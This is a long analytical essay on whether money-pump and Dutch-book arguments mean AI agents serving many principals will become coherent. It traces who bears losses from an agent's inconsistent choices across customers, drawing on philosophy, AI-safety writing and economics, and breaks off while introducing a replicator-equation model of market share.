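# Who bears the cost when an AI agent behaves inconsistently across tasks set by different principals

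## The money-pump argument and the parties to an AI agent's work

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent with inconsistent preferences, that leaves the agent with what it started with but less money. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that inconsistent preferences are irrational. Some writers on artificial intelligence use them to predict that a sufficiently capable AI system will end up consistent, because inconsistency leads to losses. They care about this because a machine that pursues bad goals very competently is dangerous.

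The money-pump argument imagines a trader who spends its own money. AI agents, which are programs that book travel, buy supplies or negotiate prices on someone's instructions, mostly spend other people's money, and one trained system can do this for a great many people at once. If its choices for one customer conflict with its choices for another, someone may well lose money, but it is much less clear who, or whether any of the loss falls on whatever produced the choices.

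### Going round in a circle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent, either one person or a group, ranks X above Y. It also sets out the properties that theorists usually want preferences to have. Preferences are complete if the agent can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good. They are transitive if an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. A cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) violates transitivity.

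Preferences can form a cycle even when there is a good reason for each one. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a buyer chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer, box 2 to box 3 because its green ball is nicer, and box 3 to box 1 because its blue ball is nicer. In each comparison, the other two balls match. Majority voting can also produce a cycle in a group whose members all have consistent preferences.

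Coherence means that an agent's choices fit a single consistent ranking of outcomes, with no cycles and no conflicting valuations. Conflicting valuations are simpler than cycles because they don't require a third item. A shopper who is willing to pay $15 for a red ball and then sell it for $13 loses $2 each time they buy and sell it.

In a money pump, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A, and a dealer makes it three offers.

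| Offer | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | $3 |

The agent has its first item, A, back but has $3 less than it started with. Its preferences haven't changed, so the dealer can start again. Decision theorists call the agent's strategy dominated because another available strategy, refusing every trade and keeping A and the $3, was better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

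The example updates an old one. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson retells the 1955 original in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A newly hired academic slips the dean $20 three times to move between three contracts with different ranks and salaries, and ends up with the first contract and $60 less. Every version needs some assumptions, and the encyclopedia names two: the agent must be able to rank packages that combine the items with money, and however much it has already paid, there must still be some sum it would pay for the next swap.

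The argument also assumes that all three trades use a single account, meaning a purse or other store of value on which gains and losses fall, and that this account belongs to the agent that chooses. The table therefore has only one "total paid" column. The agent also has to want the money. Gustafsson notes in a footnote that if you don't prefer having more money, there is nothing irrational about freely losing it. If three different people pay for the three swaps, there is no longer a single total, and that case needs separate analysis.

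The agent in the table is also short-sighted. It judges each offer as if no other would follow, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. If it knew all three offers in advance, it could work out that taking the second leads to the third, and so back to A with $3 gone. It would then stop at C, having paid $1 for something it prefers to A. Gustafsson constructs other money pumps that work against agents with foresight, but still requires the agent to know the whole set-up beforehand, because losing to someone who knows more than you is not a sign of irrationality. That requirement is a poor fit for an AI agent that gets the first offer in one task and the second, if ever, in a task for somebody else.

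### Whether incoherence has to cost anything

Many statements of the argument go well beyond cycles. They claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies. (To maximise expected utility is to give each outcome a number for how good it is, weight the numbers by how likely the outcomes are, and pick the action with the highest total.)

Critics point out that no theorem shows this. The one usually cited is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) states for a general mathematical audience in *Math for AI Safety*. According to the theorem, an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy two conditions on gambles, continuity and independence. The theorem does not involve losing money. Arguing from losses to the four conditions requires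 a separate money-pump argument for each. Gustafsson thinks the arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence succeed, but he finds only something close to a money-pump argument for continuity.

Critics object most strongly to the completeness requirement. An agent that cannot rank two options might swap the first for the second, and then the second for a slightly worse version of the first. It can avoid this by never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it can foresee the offers, this rule never forces it to act against its preferences, so gaps in a ranking need not lead to a loss. The objection is much weaker against the three-swap example, where the problem is a cycle. Cycles and conflicting valuations are the kinds of inconsistency at issue when one system works for many people.

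Another objection, from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may have wanted a few days in Paris. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the point about behaviour but denies that it settles the matter. She argues that behaviour can be incoherent when considered together with the preferences that produce it, and that an agent with conflicting preferences has something to fix however charitably an onlooker reads its actions. I think this is right, and it means that anyone studying real agents needs to know what somebody wanted from a list of trades before concluding that anything was wasted.

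### From losing money to becoming consistent

An agent that loses to a money pump won't necessarily change, because showing that it loses doesn't alter how it works. Grace describes three ways the loss might lead to change. The agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences. The loss may lead the processes that produce the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, to make it more coherent. Or coherent agents may beat incoherent ones in competition. Levine gives a recent version of the third, in which an agent with intransitive preferences pays to go round a cycle and ends "poorer than it began", so over time competition may favour agents that behave as if they had a single objective. This version requires the agent itself to get poorer, and what markets do when someone else bears the loss is a question for economics.

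*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an AI Impacts reference page written primarily by Grace, lists four conditions for the first route, in which a possible loss changes an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be between preferences it never considers together. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to be worth its attention. It must take the loss as a reason to change, when it could just as well conclude that losing the money was fine because each exchange was good. And it must be able to alter its own preferences. An outsider with power over the agent, such as its creator, can meet all these conditions on its behalf. But the creator's motive is mostly to make the agent's preferences match the creator's own, which makes the agent coherent only to the extent that the creator is. AI Impacts says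 the resulting pressure may often be too weak to matter. Grace notes that humans remain stubbornly inconsistent on some well-known choice problems after hundreds of thousands of years of this pressure.

In Grace's main example, the money lost belongs to the AI agent's user. A program named Assistant-Bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. Grace supposes that the bot wants its user to have money, which gives it a reason to become consistent, and adds in a note that makers or users who want money, and can alter the bot, would have a similar reason. But the user who loses the money usually can't retrain the bot, and the company that can retrain it loses nothing unless the user's loss is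 somehow passed on to it.

Another of Grace's notes shows how easy it is to confuse an AI's inconsistency with a mismatch between its values and its user's. In the example, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent if it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The waste comes from the difference between its valuation and yours, so making the AI more consistent with itself would not prevent it.

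Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, the most confident statement of the prediction, describes an agent that spends $150 on three taxi rides that take it from Berkeley back to Berkeley. It argues that either the agent or its programmers will notice and stop this, but it concedes two exceptions. An inconsistency might do the agent no damage, so that removing it is not worth even a little computing power. Or the process that makes the agent capable might be sure to overlook that particular inconsistency. A clash between what a system does for one person and what it does for another could fit both exceptions.

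### Who is who

Suppose a small shop asks a purchasing assistant to buy paper. The shop is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent carries out the task. The deployer is the software firm that built the assistant and offers it to shops. The developer is another company, which trained the underlying model and can change it. The paper merchant is the counterparty. Anyone else the deal affects is a bystander, such as a school that finds the merchant has sold out.

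AI companies use some of these words differently. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the developer Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, applies "principal" to everyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These include Anthropic itself, "operators", who are roughly the deployers, and users. OpenAI uses "developers" for the people who build applications on its models, so OpenAI's developers are deployers too. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI trains the models and sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. The narrow sense of "principal" is better for tracing money because it separates the customer who wanted paper from the company that trained the model.

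The roles can overlap. Someone who builds an assistant for private use is both deployer and principal. An AI agent can also assign work to other agents. Askell and colleagues describe a Claude that directs several subagents and acts as their operator or user. Whoever gave the first agent its task still pays for the work.

The more important distinction is between a model, the trained system that serves everyone, and an instance, which is one run of the model on one task and ends when the task does. Askell and colleagues mention a Claude negotiating for one person with another AI agent, possibly also a Claude, that represents someone else. Suppose both are instances of the same model, and one concedes $100 that a better negotiator would have kept. The person it represents loses $100 and the other person gains it. Because the same model ran on both sides, it makes no sense to ask how much the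 model lost.

The claim that "the agent itself loses" therefore has to be restated before anyone can test it. An instance may control a budget for an hour, but the money belongs to the principal, who gets back whatever remains. If the instance paid for only one of the three swaps, it saw nothing wrong, because a single swap looks like an ordinary purchase. It also can't normally change the model it shares with all the other instances. OpenAI's revised guidance covers how memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America, and a stored note about a bad purchase could make the next instance more careful. But the note would change only what that instance reads, not the model.

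A model has no money of its own. It can "lose" only in the sense that its developer retrains or withdraws it, or that customers go elsewhere. Each of these requires a person or company to notice the cost and have a reason to act on it. So the three ways that losses can lead to coherence, which seem direct when the chooser is spending its own money, depend here on several parties with different interests.

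Two questions remain. The first is who bears the loss when an agent's choices for different principals are inconsistent. The second is whether bearing that loss ever leads to a change in the agent's cross-task preferences, meaning the ranking of outcomes, consistent or not, that its choices show when tasks for different principals are taken together. Answering the first doesn't settle the second. Suppose the assistant overpays for the shop's paper. The shop complains, and the deployer refunds the difference and adds an instruction that caps the price of paper. The deployer now bears the loss, and the next order of paper will be sensibly priced. But the model is unchanged, so it still uses the old valuations when it orders ink for another shop.

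## Theory: one inconsistent agent, several people's accounts

A trader that goes round a cycle of trades with its own money bears the loss itself. But when two people hold the money, a bookie can make a guaranteed profit from them even though neither has made a mistake. The philosopher David Christensen published the standard example in 1991 in a paper about how people should change their beliefs over time.

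A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the bettor, that together guarantee a loss. People with inconsistent degrees of belief are vulnerable to one, much as people with circular preferences are vulnerable to a money pump. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, describe a man who is 40% confident that a Mars rover will launch and 60% confident that it will land. So he will accept $45 for a promise to pay $100 if the rover launches, and he will pay $55 for a ticket worth $100 if it lands. Taking both bets puts him $10 down. He can't win that back, because the rover can't land without launching, so he owes $100 whenever he collects $100.

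In Christensen's version, the two bettors are a husband and wife who are out shopping. He puts the chance of rain at 25% and she puts it at 50%. A bookie bets the husband $1 to his $3 that it will rain, then finds the wife and bets her $2 to her $2 that it won't.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bookie's result with the husband | +$3 | −$1 |
| Bookie's result with the wife | −$2 | +$2 |
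| Bookie's total | +$1 | +$1 |

Each bet is fair by the standards of the person who takes it. The husband, for instance, expects to win $1 three times out of four and lose $3 the other time. But the couple's joint bank account ends up $1 short whatever the weather.

Christensen called this the Double Agent Dutch Book. He did not think it showed that either spouse was irrational, since sensible people can disagree about the weather. He was criticizing a popular argument that someone who revises their beliefs in the wrong way is irrational because they will accept bets on Monday and Tuesday that add up to a sure loss. Christensen replied that by the same reasoning the husband and wife would be irrational too, because a bookie can combine the bets of any two people who disagree into a sure loss. The combined loss can't show whether the two should have agreed, because it counts against them only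 if their bets should be judged together.

The case against the bettors gets even weaker if they keep separate accounts, as two customers of an AI agent normally would, because then neither suffers a sure loss. If it rains, the husband loses $3 and the wife gains $2. If it stays dry, he gains $1 and she loses $2. Each has made a fair bet, and the sure loss appears only when somebody adds up two unrelated accounts.

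### Whether it matters that one model made both choices

One could reply that a husband and wife have two minds, whereas two instances of one model come from the same trained system. A shopper who put the chance of rain at 25% in one aisle and 50% in the next, without learning anything in between, would be making a mistake, and perhaps the model is making the same one.

Miller (2022) points out in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* that you can turn a Dutch book against one person over time into a Dutch book against two people by replacing the person's later self with somebody else. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so something other than the bets has to explain why a person's earlier and later selves should usually agree when spouses needn't.

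Easwaran and Stern propose two conditions under which parties face pressure to make their beliefs agree. The parties must share some value that the loss damages, and they must be able to coordinate. The pressure is stronger the more they share and the more easily they can coordinate. Being the same person isn't a condition, but it usually matters because a person's earlier and later selves want similar things and pass information along through memory and plans.

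Part of the inspiration came from Rowbottom's *Group level interpretations of probability* (2013), which Easwaran and Stern quote on the joint bank account. Rowbottom finds it absurd to call a couple rational if they keep losing joint funds to a bookie when they could easily talk to each other first. Easwaran and Stern mostly agree, but they think it depends on what the couple are doing. In the car park, the couple's opinions about rain don't affect anything they are doing together, and ordinary couples needn't plan for clever bookies. But inside the shop, if she expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while he expects rain and buys a roast to eat by the fire, they pay for two dinners and eat only one.

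The two conditions also explain cases in which the number of people is misleading. Two congressmen from the same party who take opposite gambles on the stock market can lose their party a point in the polls whichever way the market moves, and they should have coordinated. A billionaire donor who took the opposite gamble from one of them could do the party the same damage without being irrational, because the law forbids the two to coordinate. A single lawyer may have to argue in different trials that different people committed the same murder. If only one person did it, the lawyer's inconsistency harms a defendant who never hired the lawyer.

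Easwaran and Stern don't discuss AI, but their conditions apply to it easily. Suppose two instances of one model buy paper for two unrelated shops. The shops share no account, neither cares what the other pays, and neither instance can see the other's order. Both conditions fail, so Christensen's verdict still applies even though one model made both choices. Suppose instead that the instances are buying for two branches of the same shop and can read a common order log. If one sells surplus paper for less than the other is paying, that is an ordinary mistake, and the shop bears the loss.

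A harder case is a model that itself cares about every customer's money. Its instances would then share a value even though the customers don't, and a dollar lost to the bookie would be a loss by the model's own standards. This is the best reason to think that Christensen's verdict might not carry over. But the instances would still have to be able to coordinate, and a footnote in Easwaran and Stern shows that "able" is ambiguous. Someone who drank too much last night can't make this morning's beliefs agree with what they learned then, because they can't remember it, but the person as a whole could have managed it by drinking less. Instances with no common memory are like that person in the morning. The customer who lost the money had no say in whether the instances shared a record, but the developer or deployer could have given them one, so if anyone is at fault, it is probably one of those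 companies.

An agent may also be inconsistent because it is doing its job. Easwaran and Stern imagine Angela, who is a chemist, a Lutheran and the leader of a political party, and whose three groups disagree with one another. She can keep her own beliefs consistent and fit each group less well, or she can adapt to each group and be less consistent. They leave open what she should do. A purchasing agent has an easier choice, since its task is to serve the customer it is buying for. If it adopts each customer's tastes perfectly, its combined choices will conflict whenever the customers' tastes do.

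Miller is less willing than Christensen to excuse disagreement. He compares it to a Byzantine failure in computing, in which parts of a system report conflicting values and nothing corrects them. In his view, the couple are stuck because neither accepts the other as a trusted checker, and two people are too few to settle the matter by a vote. (In computing, a group with *t* faulty members who can send different messages to different people needs at least 3*t* + 1 members to reach agreement.) A trusted checker is easier to imagine for AI agents, since a deployer could compare the orders of all its customers. Asking several copies of the same model to vote looks less promising, because a vote helps only if most of the voters are sound, and copies of one model are likely to have the same faults.

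### Several agents with one purse

Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz tried to construct a more troubling case, in which a group is sure to lose money even though its members start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly and care only about the group's total. Their puzzle first appeared in *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?* (2009). In their later version, in *Bets on Hats* (2011), the group has common assets that each member can draw on independently. A company that lets several AI agents spend from one budget has much the same arrangement.

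Three people put on hats in the dark. A fair coin has decided whether each hat is black or white. The colours are mixed in six of the eight equally likely combinations, so everyone puts the chance of mixed colours at 75%. A bookie sells the group a ticket for $3 that pays $4 if the colours are mixed. Then the lights go on, and each person can see the other two hats but not their own. The bookie offers to buy an identical ticket from anyone in the group for $2. Somebody always sees two matching hats, and for that person the chance of mixed colours is now 50%, which makes $2 a fair price. The group has apparently bought at $3 and sold at $2, so it has lost $1 whatever the colours are.

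Bovens and Rabinowicz show that this Dutch book fails. Suppose Alice sees two matching hats, and the other two people follow the rule "sell when you see two matching hats". If the colours are mixed, only Alice would offer to sell, and the sale costs the group $2. If all three hats match, the others will offer to sell without her, and the group gains $2. The two cases are equally likely, so the group gains an average of $1 if Alice stays quiet and zero if she offers to sell. The rule therefore can't be right for all three of them. In the most natural solution nobody sells, so the bookie never gets his second bet.

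A designer writing one rule in advance for all three people could reach the same conclusion by simpler arithmetic, which is not in either paper. The colours are mixed three times out of four, so a rule of selling loses $2 three times for every time it gains $2. One person's 50% estimate is reasonable, but it is a bad guide to choosing a rule that everyone will follow.

This way out requires several possible sellers. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that the Dutch book works if only one person could be willing to take the second bet, as in their example of the husband and wife. Many of an AI agent's tasks will be like this, because one instance gets the offer and no other instance is available to take it.

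Even a successful Dutch book needn't mean that anything is wrong. In their earlier paper, Bovens and Rabinowicz say that a sure group loss would be worrying if the members were all trying to help the group, but much less so if each were pursuing their own gain, since people who do that often leave the group worse off. Instances that work for separate customers are closer to the second case, because each manages its own account. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak 2014) likewise extends Dutch-book arguments to groups whose members have different opinions but the same values, whereas an AI agent's customers may have nothing in common except wanting to pay less.

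### A cycle with three people paying

None of these works covers an agent with circular preferences where a different person pays for each swap. The hypothetical example below and the conclusions drawn from it are this report's own.

Three people use the same purchasing agent. Rosa owns item B, Sam owns C and Tess owns A. The agent swaps Rosa's B for an A, Sam's C for a B and Tess's A for a C, and a dealer charges $1 for each swap. The agent has now chosen A over B, B over C and C over A, the same cycle as in the single-account money pump. The three people still hold one A, one B and one C between them, but they have $3 less. The agent had no money, so it lost nothing.

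Who is worse off depends on what the three people wanted.

| Values | Rosa (B for A) | Sam (C for B) | Tess (A for C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All value A, B and C at $10, $8 and $6 | +$1 | +$1 | −$5 | −$3 |
| Each values the new item $2 above the old one | +$1 | +$1 | +$1 | +$3 |
| All value A, B and C at $10.20, $10.10 and $10.00 | −$0.90 | −$0.90 | −$1.20 | −$3 |

In the first row, Tess bears more than the entire joint loss, while Rosa and Sam gain. If she complains, it will be about a bad swap, because she doesn't know she is part of a cycle.

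The second row is harmless, because the three people have different tastes and each ends up with something they like better. They could have saved the $3 by swapping with each other directly, but that is an objection only to the dealer's fee. Nobody would be better served by an agent with a single ranking of A, B and C, since any such ranking would be wrong for at least one of them.

In the third row, the loss is spread about evenly. Rosa and Sam receive better items than they gave up, but they pay $1 for a 10-cent improvement. A loss of about $1 on a $10 item may be too small for anyone to complain about.

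The agent does the same thing in all three rows and the dealer always makes $3, so you can't tell from a list of trades which row you're looking at. Easwaran and Stern mention proposals to measure how incoherent someone's beliefs are by how much a bookie could take from them. A similar measure for preferences would give all three rows the same score, even though everyone is better off in the second row.

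Grace's Assistant-Bot shows that the harm from inconsistent choices can depend on whether one person pays for all of them. The program ends up paying $6 a week for a gym its user can visit only in the evenings. The user could have kept the $5 membership, which had no such restriction, so the bot wastes at least $52 a year of the user's money. But suppose the bot made the same three purchases for three different people. One wants a basic membership, another thinks morning classes are worth an extra $2, and a third, who already pays $7 but goes only in the evening, is glad to save $1. None of them is worse off than before. The evening visitor should have moved to the $5 membership, but that is a single piece of poor advice, and you could spot it without knowing about the other two customers.

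### Correcting tasks one at a time

The first row of the table is an instance of a general result. Suppose the principals have a shared standard, meaning a ranking of outcomes on which they agree, with no ties. A series of swaps that ends with the item it started from can't move up the ranking at every step, so in at least one swap a principal gives up a better item for a worse one.

With money values the result can be stated more exactly. Let *v* be the value that every principal puts on an item. Principal *i* gives up item *xᵢ*, receives item *xᵢ₊₁* and pays a fee *pᵢ*, so that their gain is

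*gᵢ* = *v*(*xᵢ₊₁*) − *v*(*xᵢ*) − *pᵢ*.

When you add up the gains around a complete cycle, the value of each item appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These values cancel, so the principals together lose the sum of the fees, and at least one of them loses at least the average fee. In the example, the average fee is $1, and the largest loss to any one principal is $5 in the first row and $1.20 in the third.

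So if somebody corrected every task that went against the shared standard, the cycle would disappear without anyone looking for it, because the standard itself is consistent. In the first row, it is enough to stop the agent from swapping A for C. The remaining choices put A over B and B over C, which is consistent. Nobody has to compare Tess's order with Rosa's and Sam's, or to have heard of money pumps. This is a much more ordinary way for an agent to become consistent than noticing its own inconsistency and reforming itself.

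A refund alone would only remove Tess's reason to complain, so the correction has to change the agent's choice. It also has to apply to the right task, since an extra check on Rosa's and Sam's orders would do nothing about the swap that went wrong.

Some kinds of conflict would remain even if someone diligently tried to correct each task. If the principals want different things, as in the second row, there is no mistake to correct. If they are indifferent between the items, no swap goes against the ranking and the only loss is the fee, so someone who checks which item arrived but not what it cost will find nothing wrong. Near-ties are almost as hard to catch. In the third row, the same check would pass Rosa's and Sam's swaps and fail only Tess's, over a difference of 20 cents. A principal who doesn't know what an item is worth can't report even a large error. Tess, for example, may be quite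 happy with her C if she doesn't know that her A was worth $10.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) describes a different sort of loss that checking single tasks would miss. She asks whether an artificial agent should act for the individual who uses it or for someone, such as its designer or a regulator, who controls many agents' choices at once. In one of her cases, an automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it is certain to save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. But over a hundred independent cases, always making the cautious choice saves 100 people, while always making the risky one saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving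 fewer than 100.

Thoma says nobody here is inconsistent, because the individual and the designer face different decisions. There isn't a cycle either. If each rescue centre's managers prefer caution, all hundred decisions will pass a check against what the managers wanted, yet on average 50 more people will die across the hundred. The people who die are not the agent's principals, and most of them would never know that a different policy might have saved them.

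### Two prices for the same thing

Conflicting prices are a simpler case than a cycle. Suppose the agent sells an item for one customer at $5 and, the same afternoon, buys an identical one for another customer at $7. A third party who buys at the first price and sells at the second makes $2. This is the Double Agent Dutch Book without the bets on the weather, and this analysis is also new.

The $2 loss is certain, but it is less clear who bore it. If both customers could have traded elsewhere at $6, each lost $1. If the going price was $5, the buyer lost the whole $2, and if it was $7, the seller did. For any going price *m* from $5 to $7, the seller loses *m* − 5 and the buyer loses 7 − *m*, which adds up to $2.

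Some things, such as a second-hand desk or a one-off piece of work, may have no going price. Suppose the seller would have accepted anything above $4 and got $5, while the buyer would have paid up to $9 and paid $7. The seller is $1 better off and the buyer is $2 better off. If the deployer checks only whether each customer gained from the deal, both tasks pass, and the agent can go on using two prices indefinitely. If it checks whether each customer got the best price available, at least one task fails, because the two customers could have traded with each other at $6 and both done better. Neither customer knows that the other exists, so somebody has to see both tasks to apply the stricter check. Correcting the tasks one at a time was attractive because it seemed not to require this.

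The conflict is far more serious when there is a single budget. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses a dilemma from a psychology experiment published in 2000, in which a hospital administrator must decide whether to spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old. Suppose the administrator pays for it and then turns down a $200,000 treatment that would save somebody else. At $200,000 each, the transplant money could have saved up to five people. Like the buyer and the seller, the patients are separate people, but one budget pays for all of them and the hospital has the same aim for each. The inconsistent valuations therefore mean that fewer people are saved, which gives the administrator a reason to fix them even if nobody at the hospital cares about money for its own sake.

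The buyer and the seller have no such administrator. The deployer may hold records of both deals, but it has lost nothing and may never compare them. The third party knows both prices, but it made $2 from the difference and so has a reason not to mention it.

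## Economic theory: what competition selects when the chooser does not pay

Economists optimistically argue that traders who choose badly run out of money in a competitive market. They lose it to people who choose better, and the less money they have, the less they influence prices. If the same thing happened to AI agents, an agent that sells an item at $5 for one customer and buys it at $7 for another would soon disappear, even if neither customer noticed or complained.

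### How bad traders lose their influence

The economist Armen Alchian gave an early version of the argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that profitable firms survive and others copy them, whether or not anyone chose the profitable policy on purpose.

Individual traders with less accurate beliefs lose wealth to those with more accurate ones. Suppose Ann and Bob bet on the weather every day, and it rains half the time. Ann puts the chance of rain at 50% and Bob puts it at 80%. Each starts with $100 and stakes all their money every day, split between rain and sun according to their beliefs. The pot is divided in proportion to how much each staked on the correct outcome. A rainy day multiplies Bob's wealth relative to Ann's by 80/50, or 1.6, and a dry day multiplies it by 20/50, or 0.4. After one rainy day and one dry day, his relative wealth is 64% of what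 it was. After ten of each, he has about $2 of the $200. He still puts the chance of rain at 80%, but his bets now have little effect on the odds.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when this happens in a whole economy. If markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible event, a trader's survival depends entirely on their beliefs and patience. Other things being equal, the market favours traders who update their beliefs by Bayes's rule and who initially gave the truth some chance. If markets are incomplete, traders' tastes can also affect their survival, and traders with accurate beliefs may not prevail. In later work, they showed that some traders who meet the known conditions for survival don't survive, even in complete markets.

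The theory is a poor fit for an AI agent with inconsistent preferences. It concerns mistaken beliefs, and each trader in it has consistent preferences. More importantly, the traders bet their own money. Bob could go on betting badly forever if a stranger handed him another $100 every morning. A purchasing agent is in that position because a customer gives it a fresh budget with every order.

Financial markets have a similar problem when new money keeps arriving. In *Nonrational Actors and Financial Market Behavior*, Zeckhauser, Patel and Hendricks (1991) call profiting from other people's poor decisions "poaching" and argue that the effect of irrationality on a market depends on how much poaching is possible. Nobody else gains when a commuter's "shortcut" adds ten minutes to the drive, so nobody looks for such commuters. On the New York Stock Exchange, poachers keep prices so accurate that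 someone who picks shares by astrology loses little beyond the trading costs. But poachers can run out of money before prices correct. An investor who correctly saw in the mid-1980s that Japanese shares were overpriced, and bet against them, would have lost money every year from 1985 to 1989. Zeckhauser and colleagues say prices can stay wrong for a long time if irrational investors keep bringing in enough new money.

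### Losing nothing and staying inconsistent

Even a trader who spends their own money may not lose any. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes two conclusions that economists draw from the money-pump argument. Some say that people with inconsistent preferences will go bankrupt and so won't matter much to the economy. Others say that such preferences must be rare, because we rarely see people trade themselves into poverty. Both conclusions assume that inconsistent preferences lead to losses.

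Laibson's example is a consumer called Naif, who has six units of consumption spread over three days: 3, 2 and 1. Each day, Naif gives consumption on any later day half the weight of consumption that day. On day 1, Naif therefore weights days 2 and 3 equally and wants to even out consumption between them. On day 2, Naif wants to consume more that day and less on day 3, but didn't foresee this change.

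| | One dealer | Competing dealers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the day 1 trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the day 2 trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A dealer without competitors can offer trades that Naif only just accepts, and Naif ends up with less on all three days. When dealers compete, they offer better prices, and Naif trades one way and then back without losing anything.

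In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove more generally that, in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with (a Dutch book). This holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour, provided their preferences are time-separable, which roughly means they value each period's consumption separately and add up the results. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that trading costs make Dutch books plausible again, but only for people who are wrong about what they will do later. That exception could matter for AI agents, since one instance usually has no information about what another will choose for the next customer.

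The theorem is about one consumer over time, so it applies to an agent with many customers only by analogy. Still, it counts against the expectation that losses will make agents consistent. Naif's preferences are as inconsistent in the competitive market as they were with the single dealer, but they no longer cost Naif any money, so Naif has no financial reason to change them.

Naif can also end up worse off without falling victim to a Dutch book. If Naif starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 instead, competitive trading again leads to 3, 2 and 1. The total is still six and no dealer has made a profit, but the result is worse than the starting point by Naif's preferences on each of the three days. Laibson shows that a consumer who foresaw this would end up with the same amounts.

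Markets can also look orderly when the people in them have no sensible preferences. Gary Becker argued in 1962, in a passage quoted by the newsletter Fresh Economic Thinking, that demand falls as prices rise even if many households are irrational. Suppose shoppers each have $12 to spend on apples and pears at $1 each, and pick the number of apples at random. They buy six apples on average. If the price of apples rises to $2, nobody can afford more than six, and the average drops to three. Demand falls as the textbooks predict, but only because the shoppers can't afford as many apples. Econlib recounts Israel Kirzner's objection that a market can't reach equilibrium unless somebody in it acts on purpose, because not everyone can take prices as given.

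Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested a similar idea by replacing human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. Their one rule was that no program could buy for more than an item was worth to it or sell for less than its cost. With only this rule, the market achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, even though the programs learned nothing. A deployer's cap on the price of paper works in much the same way, since it improves the purchases without changing the model.

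Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that prices can still reflect what people want if each consumer is small and their AI agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Copies of one model may not meet these conditions, because they are likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

### An agent with nothing to take

Another way to make someone choose carefully is to make them pay for the harm they cause, but this works badly if they can't pay. Shavell (1986) observes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose.

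Suppose a precaution costs $500 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident by one percentage point. It prevents $1,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But a person with only $30,000 can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves them only $300 and they won't take it.

In Shavell's model, a person with assets *y* takes care at cost *x* and has a chance *p*(*x*) of causing an accident with harm *L*. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A risk-neutral person who must pay for any harm they cause but owns less than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. The less they own, the less care they take, and below some level of wealth they take none. Making people pay only when they were careless works better, because they can avoid liability by being careful, but this also fails if they own little enough.

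An AI agent has no assets, so *y* is zero. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because the people in Shavell's model want to keep their money and an AI agent may not. One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to someone who has assets and can control the person causing the harm, as when an employer pays for an employee's accident. For an AI agent, that would be the developer or deployer, if the law makes them pay.

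Hadfield and Koh discuss the alternative of making AI agents legal persons that can be sued, and note that each agent would then need assets in its own name for a court to seize. Those assets could compensate a customer who overpaid for paper. But they would improve the next purchase only if losing them affected how the agent chose, or if whoever had to replace them could change the model.

### Market share instead of wealth

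A model's market share is the closest thing it has to wealth. If customers leave, it makes fewer choices, much as Bob placed smaller bets when he had less money. The replicator equation, a simple tool from evolutionary biology, shows how far this could favour consistency.

Suppose two models compete for the same tasks. Let *x* be model 1's share of them, and let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the average value per task that customers think they get from each model. Then

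d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*q*₁ − *q*₂).

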